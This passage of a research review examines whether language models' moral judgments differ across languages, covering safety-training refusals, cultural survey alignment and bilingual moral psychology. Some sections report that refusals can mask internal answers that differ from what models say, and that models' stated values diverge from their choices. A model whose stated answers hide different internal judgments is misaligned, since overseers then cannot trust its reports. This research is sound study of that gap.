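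Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, found neurons that serve many cultures. They scored each neuron by its estimated effect on correct answers to questions about everyday life in 16 countries. Suppressing fewer than 1% of the neurons in Gemma 3 12B cut its accuracy on new topics from 64% to 38%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on questions of etiquette fell less, from 59% to 52%.

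Other neurons mattered mainly for one country and closely related countries, so suppressing the Mexican set also hurt answers about Spain. This pattern was weaker for etiquette, which suggests that country-specific neurons encode less about norms than about facts. Yamamoto and colleagues couldn't reproduce the earlier results in Gemma 3 12B, where the neurons chosen by entropy barely affected scores. Neither study tested parallel moral dilemmas, so they provide at best indirect evidence of separate moral processing in each language.

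*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a sharper separation in Qwen2.5 3B, whose predictions for the same social concepts in English and Swahili grew further apart from layer to layer. The paper interprets this as two separate pathways, but the predictions may have diverged only because the model was about to produce text in different languages. Harrasse and colleagues found middle layers shared across languages in an even smaller Llama model, including when it completed "The best dish is..." with different foods in different languages.

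In factual recall, when a model's workings differ between languages, its answers tend to differ too. Ai and colleagues found that neurons contributed almost equally to an English statement and to a version with an Indonesian name in it, but the contributions differed somewhat more with a Tamil name. Answers were also less consistent for languages unlike English.

### Uniform answers after safety training

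After pretraining, developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests and avoid offensive statements. This could teach a model to give the same cautious answer in every language while its internal representations still differ between languages.

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, found something similar when they asked 26 models 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. When a model refused to answer, they compared the probabilities it gave to the permitted answers at that point with the country's survey results.

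On 29 sensitive questions, such as those about homosexuality and domestic violence, these hidden answers matched the survey averages slightly better (0.718, where 1 is a perfect match) than the answers models gave openly (0.690). In OLMo 3 32B, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9% to 36% over three stages of training, but the accuracy of its open answers did not fall. The extra refusals therefore seem to reflect a change in what the model would say more than in what it represented.

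The comparison is imperfect because the models refused some questions more often than others. They refused most often on LGBTQ topics, where public opinion may be one-sided and therefore easy to predict. Zahraei and colleagues also did not test whether matching refusals in two languages hide different answers.

Uniform answers can have a simpler cause, which is that a model only weakly represents the differences between countries. The models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 46.5% of questions in English and 66.5% in Arabic. Inside three of the models, the features that best identified Arabic text were far more reliable than those that identified any single country. Weak representation of country differences therefore probably explains the uniform answers, and there may be few such differences inside the models that the answers fail to show.

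Safety training doesn't have a uniform effect either. In the figures from Aziz and colleagues, models refuse far fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that assistant training made Llama more willing to put personal preferences above cultural norms, and DeepSeek and Mistral less willing. Matching refusals may also be weak evidence of shared moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that the internal directions for refusal and for moral judgment were largely separate in both OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1 8B. In OLMo 3, refusal responded to signs of harm but not to the wider moral content behind the model's judgments. Llama's refusals did respond to wider moral content, so refusals may not be weak evidence in every model.

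Another sign of hidden differences would be a model that gives the same answers about its values in two languages but makes different choices, or gives different answers but makes the same choices. The closest study, *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), compares models rather than languages. It gave ten models a questionnaire about their values and 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on Reddit posts, in which each option served a different value. In the multiple-choice questions, every pair of models favoured the values in almost the same proportions, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00, but the models' choices had an average correlation of only 0.32 with their questionnaire answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's questionnaire answers differed noticeably from those of the other models, but its choices were similar to theirs.

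Those near-perfect correlations compare totals, and two models can favour a value equally often but on different questions. The gap between the values models profess and the choices they make also depends on the answer format. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found a much closer match when models could give neutral answers about abstract values. When they could also give neutral answers about concrete situations, the correlation fell to around zero or below.

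### When a hidden difference matters

If a model's answers also agree on new cases, it may not matter how it reaches them. Some internal differences are harmless. A model could score harm from 0 to 1 in English and from 0 to 10 in Chinese, with thresholds of 0.5 and 5, and its verdicts would always match. It could also do the same work at different layers in different languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the refusal directions for Bashkir and Tajik corresponded to the English one, but at shifted layers, so a comparison at matching layers would have exaggerated the difference.

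But agreement on new cases is reassuring only if those cases include acts on which the rules could give different verdicts. Researchers would need stories in which harm and disrespect vary separately, like the courteous sale and the private mockery in the table. Speakers of each language should rate both qualities, since translation might change how disrespectful an act sounds. If two rules gave different verdicts on 10% of such stories, a random sample of 30 would show no difference only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

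A hidden difference can also make judgments differ between languages later, when a developer changes the model. Suppose further training makes harm count 1.5 times as much in both languages. An act with h = 0.4 and d = 0.3 was acceptable under both original rules. After the change, its total is 0.60 in English and 0.42 in Chinese, so the model condemns it only in English.

Interventions could reveal the difference beforehand, even with ordinary test items. Both original rules condemn an act that scores 0.7 for harm and 0.7 for disrespect. If researchers remove the information about disrespect, the English total stays at 0.7 but the Chinese total falls to 0.28, and the Chinese verdict flips. Researchers would have to locate that information separately in each language, and check that the model could still answer factual questions about the story after the removal.

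A further test could use methods from research on grammar. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) isolated the mechanism for a construction, such as subject–verb agreement, within each language, then tried to transfer it to other languages. The transfer worked consistently in four models, and it worked better between similar languages. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) applied interventions to subject–verb agreement in 29 languages and found that the attention heads shared by languages with verb conjugation play similar roles in each.

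Researchers could replace the mechanism behind a model's moral verdicts in Chinese with the one behind its verdicts in English, then test the model on stories that separate harm from disrespect. If the Chinese verdicts stayed the same, the two mechanisms would be interchangeable for those stories, even if they differed internally. If the verdicts changed only on those stories, the earlier agreement would have depended on the choice of test items.

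## Does switching language bring in the values of its speakers?

Switching language usually changes a model's answers, but it brings them only slightly closer to the values of that language's speakers, and not reliably. Naming a country tends to help more, and asking the model to predict how people there would answer often helps most. Even then, recent models' answers vary far less between societies than people's survey answers do.

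If a model answers differently in Chinese and English because it has learned how Chinese and American people see things, some of its inconsistency is cultural knowledge rather than a defect. Models scored low against native speakers' labels in Arabic and Hindi, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation because so few people judged each scenario. Large international surveys provide a better test.

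### Evidence that language carries culture

Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave four models the MFQ-2 moral foundations questionnaire in Arabic, Chinese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each of its 36 statements describes them. Each model completed the official translations 100 times per language. Scores on all six foundations differed significantly between languages, and the size of the differences varied by model. Aksoy concludes that the models adapt to each language rather than imposing English norms everywhere.

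The scores support this conclusion only weakly. In follow-up tests, English did not differ significantly from the other languages on most foundations, with Spanish the main exception. One would expect small differences from English if English norms did carry over.

The differences that did appear don't seem to reflect culture very much. Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo scored lower on all six foundations in Arabic, Chinese, Farsi and Japanese, taken together, than in the four European languages. They may simply have given lower ratings overall in those languages, much as some models in Li and colleagues' study were more lenient in Chinese without changing their priorities. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, that Aksoy's models rated purity higher in the European languages, whereas earlier research found that models with a Western bias rate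 purity low.

Aksoy also compared the models with 100 people in each of six languages. There was one comparison for each pairing of model and foundation, and in 19 of the 24, the model's scores differed significantly from the human scores. The models matched people most closely in English and deviated more in Arabic and Japanese.

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found shifts in the direction a cultural explanation predicts. They gave GPT a large set of psychological measures in Chinese and English. Its Chinese answers were more interdependent (they put more weight on a person's ties to others) and more holistic (they focused more on context and less on separate objects). Baidu's Ernie showed the same pattern, according to a summary by MIT Sloan.

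Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute this interpretation. Their concern is reasonable, since Khan and colleagues found that reordering the answer options could shift a model's answers by more than the usual difference between countries. Comparing two languages on two traits also gives few chances to disprove the cultural explanation, and neither trait is a moral judgment.

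The best evidence for the cultural explanation comes from Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They used 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which interviews at least 1,000 people in each participating country, and chose ten countries where all the interviews were in one language. Eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, stated what percentage of answers each option should receive. For a question with n options, the alignment score is

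1 − D / (n − 1),

where D is the average number of steps along the answer scale that responses would have to move to turn the model's percentages into the country's. A perfect match scores 1.

Using the country's language raised the score in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. These are the averages over the eight models for the two countries that Liu and colleagues report most fully:

| Prompt | China | Germany |
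|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| Local language, no country named | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| English, model told to answer as a member of that country | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Local language and the same instruction | 0.859 | 0.877 |

For both countries, the local language helped as much as an explicit instruction, and the two together helped more. But the gains are small, since on a question with four options, a rise of 0.024 brings the average response about 0.07 of a step closer to the survey.

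The task may also make an effect of language more likely, because a model asked for percentages has to choose a population, and a question in Chinese suggests Chinese people. Liu and colleagues may therefore have measured how well the models guess whom a question is about and what those people think, rather than whether the models' own moral judgments move towards those of their users.

### More variation, but in the wrong places

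Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, asked for the model's own judgment. They had GPT-4o mini rate how justifiable 13 kinds of conduct are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), using questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They asked every question ten times in each language that a country's interviewers had used. Where there were several languages, they weighted the answers by each language's share of the interviews. The distance between two countries is then

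√[((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (a_n − b_n)²) / n],

where a and b are the countries' average ratings on the n items. Vicario and colleagues calculated it once from the survey and once from the model's answers.

The model's ratings varied substantially between languages, but the variation did not reproduce the differences between nations in the survey. Many Western and non-Western countries were closer together in the model's answers than in the survey, while countries within each group were about as far apart or slightly farther apart. The model matched public opinion best for English-speaking and Western European countries.

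Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex accounted for most of the differences between countries that the model did not reproduce. National averages on these subjects are far apart, but the model's ratings clustered in the range typical of Western countries whatever the language. People in nearly every country reject political violence, yet the model's ratings of it varied with the language, creating differences that hardly exist between the populations.

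GPT-4o mini is an old and small model, so these results may not describe current ones. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested four stronger models against a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Respondents rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). The scenarios combined 15 behaviours, such as laughing, arguing and kissing, with ten situations. The models had to predict each society's average rating of each scenario.

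Eriksson and colleagues measured the size and pattern of the predicted differences separately. For size, they divided the standard deviation of the model's predictions across societies by that of the survey averages. For pattern, they correlated the predictions with the averages. If three societies have averages of −1, 0 and 1, and a model predicts −0.4, 0 and 0.4, its predictions match the pattern exactly, with a correlation of 1, but have only 40% of the spread.

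All four models predicted less than half the measured spread, from 43% for GPT-5.4 to 49% for GPT-5. They were good at predicting which everyday scenarios people within a society find more acceptable, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but poor at predicting how those norms differ across societies, where the average correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33.

Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in behaviour that some consider vulgar. Most survey respondents were students, but this is unlikely to explain the poor results, because the averages for students alone were almost identical to those for the full samples.

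Those predictions came from English prompts. For 16 societies and 30 of the scenarios, Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test in the language of the survey:

| Model | Spread, English prompt | Spread, local language | Correlation, English prompt | Correlation, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 58% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 72% | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 82% | 0.24 | 0.29 |
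| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 58% | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Using local languages helped every model, but Claude's spread doubled while its correlation barely changed. Most of the added variation therefore did not match real differences between societies.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When all the questions were in one language, GPT-5.4's predictions had about 36% of the measured spread on average, the same as in English. When each country's questions were in its own language, the figure was 75%. Some of the variation therefore seems to have come from a shift in GPT-5.4's ratings when it answered in Turkish or German, which had little to do with the country in question. Researchers who compare each language only with its own country would mistake such a shift for cultural difference.

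Algeria and Saudi Arabia make an especially clean comparison because respondents in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models recovered the difference between the two societies, although the prompts named the country. For every point by which the societies differed, the models predicted a difference of between −0.02 and 0.10 points in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. The comparison leaves out kissing, one of the behaviours the models predicted best, because the survey did not ask about it in Saudi Arabia.

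### Why a language is a poor stand-in for a culture

The most obvious problem, as the Arabic case shows, is that many countries can share one language. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) give Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Spanish as examples in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They add that many people have to work in English but want to express their own values, not American ones.

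Even a model with perfect knowledge of every country could not match the values of a user's country from language alone. Suppose half of its Arabic users live in a country where 20% of people accept divorce, and the other half in one where 60% do. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, its best estimate is 40%, which is 20 points off for both.

Vicario and colleagues' method has the same limit. In twelve of the places in their data, from Argentina to Puerto Rico, all the interviews were in Spanish, so the model's scores for them are identical. About 86% of the interviews in Kenya were in English, so Kenya's score is based mostly on the model's answers in English. Some of the missing variation therefore comes from using language to represent countries.

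The text available in a language is not a representative sample of its speakers' views either, because governments, newspapers and companies produce much of it and many speakers write little or nothing online. Osmonbekov (2026) reports on a *Nature* study that found that Chinese state-controlled media had entered models' training data and could influence their answers about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The Chinese text does affect the answers, but this effect may reflect what the state publishes more than what Chinese speakers believe.

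People within a country also disagree. Haslett and colleagues compared individuals' MFQ-2 answers with the Chinese average and found that the average was, on the whole, slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese respondents. A model that reproduced that average perfectly would still predict a particular Chinese user's views poorly.

### Separating the language from the country

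If language is an ambiguous signal, stating the country should work better. Several studies have tested the two separately.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and a conflict between a career and duty to parents. Some prompts were in English and others in the main language of one of ten countries, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist).

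Stating the country had a larger effect than switching language in all three models, although that comparison is imperfect because the English prompts without a country served only as an American baseline. The clearest test of language is to keep the stated country the same and replace English with the local language. This made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, and did not significantly change GPT-5.4's. The shifts in Claude and Gemini are unlikely to both be towards the speakers' values, because they went in opposite directions on the same dilemmas in the same countries.

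On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than Jeripity Venkata's survey benchmark. I would not put much weight on that number. For instance, the benchmark for the arranged-marriage dilemma is a rescaled survey answer about divorce, and a point on that scale may not equal a point on the advice scale.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, separated the signals more finely, with 101 questions from the World Values Survey. One prompt changed only the language. The others used the same language and also mentioned a country, in one of three ways:

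- the user comes from that country
- the model should answer as if it came from that country
- the model should predict how someone from that country would answer

Wedgwood and colleagues took each model's plain English answer as its starting point and calculated

gain = distance from the English answer to the survey − distance from the new answer to the survey.

Distances run from 0 to 1, and a positive gain means that the prompt brought the answer closer to the people surveyed.

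| Model | Language only | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language altered the answers. GPT-5.4's answers moved by an average of 0.137 but ended up very slightly further from the survey than before. Someone measuring only flip rates would have seen that language matters, but not that the answers had moved no closer to the speakers' views.

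These results appear to contradict those of Liu and colleagues, who found that language helped in most cases. Different tasks may explain this. Wedgwood and colleagues asked for a single answer, and their language-only prompt gave the model no reason to describe a population. Liu and colleagues asked for percentages, which is closer to the prediction task, where the models did best.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025) tested ten models and also found that stating a cultural perspective explicitly improved the match with human values more than using the local language did. Combining the two worked no better than stating the perspective in English, though Liu and colleagues found an extra benefit from the combination.

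### Judging and predicting

Asking a model whether divorce is justifiable calls for a judgment, while asking it how people in Egypt would answer that question calls for a prediction that can be checked against a survey. A model that gives the same judgment in English and Arabic may still be able to predict Egyptian opinion accurately.

A model's judgments can therefore look uniform even if its knowledge is good. Suppose that its default rating for divorce is 7 out of 10, and that it correctly predicts 3 for one country and 8 for another. If the language moves its own rating a fifth of the way towards the prediction, the ratings are

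0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.2 and 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.2.

The countries differ by 5 points, but the model's ratings differ by 1. The same compression could explain why differences shrank in Vicario and colleagues' results, since they asked for the model's own ratings.

Eriksson and colleagues asked the models for predictions, so a strong default opinion is a less plausible explanation for the missing spread in their study. The models may have lacked knowledge of particular societies, or the prompts may have failed to draw it out. When the prompt named no society, the answers of GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were closest to their predictions for the United States. Claude's were closest to its prediction for Australia, with the United States second. None of the four models came unusually close to Americans' actual survey answers, so the default is better described as each model's idea of American norms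 than as the actual norms.

The prediction task draws out some kinds of knowledge better than others. In Wedgwood and colleagues' study, gains were largest on religion and smallest on matters such as trust in institutions. Predictions improved most for Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and least for Britain, Canada and the United States. The models seem to capture large, widely discussed contrasts and miss finer ones, which could easily turn into stereotyping. In Jeripity Venkata's data, Japan was the only country whose users received advice more collectivist than the survey benchmark.

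A model's cultural knowledge may not depend on the language of the prompt. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) traced how models adapt their answers to a culture and found the same mechanism across languages. A single steering vector worked in several languages and on several tasks. If moral knowledge works the same way, Arabic text is only one way to cue what a model knows about Egypt, and naming Egypt in an English sentence is a more precise way.

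### Chinese and American models

A model's values might depend more on its developer's home country than on the language of the prompt. Haslett and colleagues tested this with ten Chinese and ten American models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model answered the MFQ-2 and 19 questions about whether certain conduct is justifiable, in English and Chinese. The prompt described the model as Chinese, described it as American, or gave no nationality. The researchers standardised the ratings so that a habit of rating high or low would not count as a difference in values. They then compared the ratings with those of thousands of people in the two countries.

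All 20 models answered both surveys more like American respondents than Chinese ones. On the questions about conduct, where identical patterns of answers would score 1, similarity to American respondents was about 0.30 higher than to Chinese ones. Prompting in a nationality's own language raised similarity to that nationality by about 0.04, as did a matching persona, but neither effect was nearly large enough to close the gap.

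A few topics account for much of the models' resemblance to Americans. Both rated statements about care highly, while the Chinese respondents rated them near their own average. The models and Americans also found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment less justifiable. Haslett and colleagues suspect that training models to be harmless favours the American pattern on care, and that Chinese companies use similar methods and much of the same English text. They could not check this because the companies do not publish their training data.

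*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior (2025)* reports a similar result. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 matched American survey answers closely, and neither prompting them in Chinese nor telling them to take a Chinese perspective made them match Chinese answers well. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 adapted to both countries. The older GPT-4 was closer to Chinese answers when the prompt was in English, the opposite of what we would expect if switching language brought in the values of its speakers.

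A model's origin may matter more for its politics than for its morality. PsyPost describes research in which models' ideological leanings tended to follow those of their creators and differed between Chinese and English prompts. Political content is an obvious target for deliberate control by a company or government, whereas attitudes to care or casual sex may come from general training data.

Building a model for a particular language doesn't guarantee cultural fit either. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais, an Arabic-centred model, on questions about Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. When the models were asked to predict how people there would answer, Jais's answers moved away from the survey results (−0.022), while GPT-5.4's moved towards them (0.114). Jais is far smaller than the other models tested, so the comparison shows only that specialising in a language did not make up for its other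 weaknesses.

### When people switch languages

People's moral judgments also change with language, and not necessarily because of the second language's culture. In *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), Costa, Foucart and colleagues gave bilinguals the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a man into its path. In one experiment, 20% of participants said they would push him when they read the dilemma in their native language, compared with 33% in a foreign one. In another, with 725 participants, the figures were 18% and 44%.

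The second experiment combined Spanish speakers who had learned English with English speakers who had learned Spanish, in roughly similar numbers. If each language brought in its speakers' values, the two groups' judgments should have shifted in opposite directions, and the shifts should have largely cancelled out. Participants in both groups had in common that one of the two languages was foreign to them.

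The effect also depended on the dilemma. When participants could save the five by pulling a switch that diverted the trolley towards one person, 81% approved in their native language and 80% in the foreign one. Costa and colleagues propose that a foreign language weakens emotional reactions, which matter more when the act is pushing someone to his death.

Later research supports the effect but complicates the explanation. Meta-analyses by Circi and colleagues (2021) and Del Maschio and colleagues (2022) found that the effect holds on average, though Čavar and Tytus (2018) found none in highly proficient Croatian–German bilinguals living in Germany. Hayakawa and colleagues (2017) concluded that using a foreign language makes people less concerned about breaking moral rules, without making them deliberate more. Białek and colleagues (2019) found that it reduced people's sensitivity to both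 rules and consequences.

A person can give different moral verdicts in two languages without adopting a second set of values, so a model's different verdicts are not in themselves evidence of cultural knowledge. The human findings also suggest that proficiency in a language affects people's verdicts, as it does for models.

The comparison between people and models does not extend to the cause. People usually learn their first language in childhood, among family, and a foreign one later, often in a classroom, which may be why the foreign one stirs less emotion. A model learns its languages from text, often in the same training run, and the studies of models do not show that it has emotional reactions that a foreign language could weaken. It also has no obvious native language. English comes closest for many models, but Ernie comes from a Chinese company, so one would expect Chinese to be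 the least foreign language to it. Geipel and colleagues (2015) found that people judge moral violations less harshly in a foreign language, whereas Ernie became much more lenient when it reasoned in Chinese.
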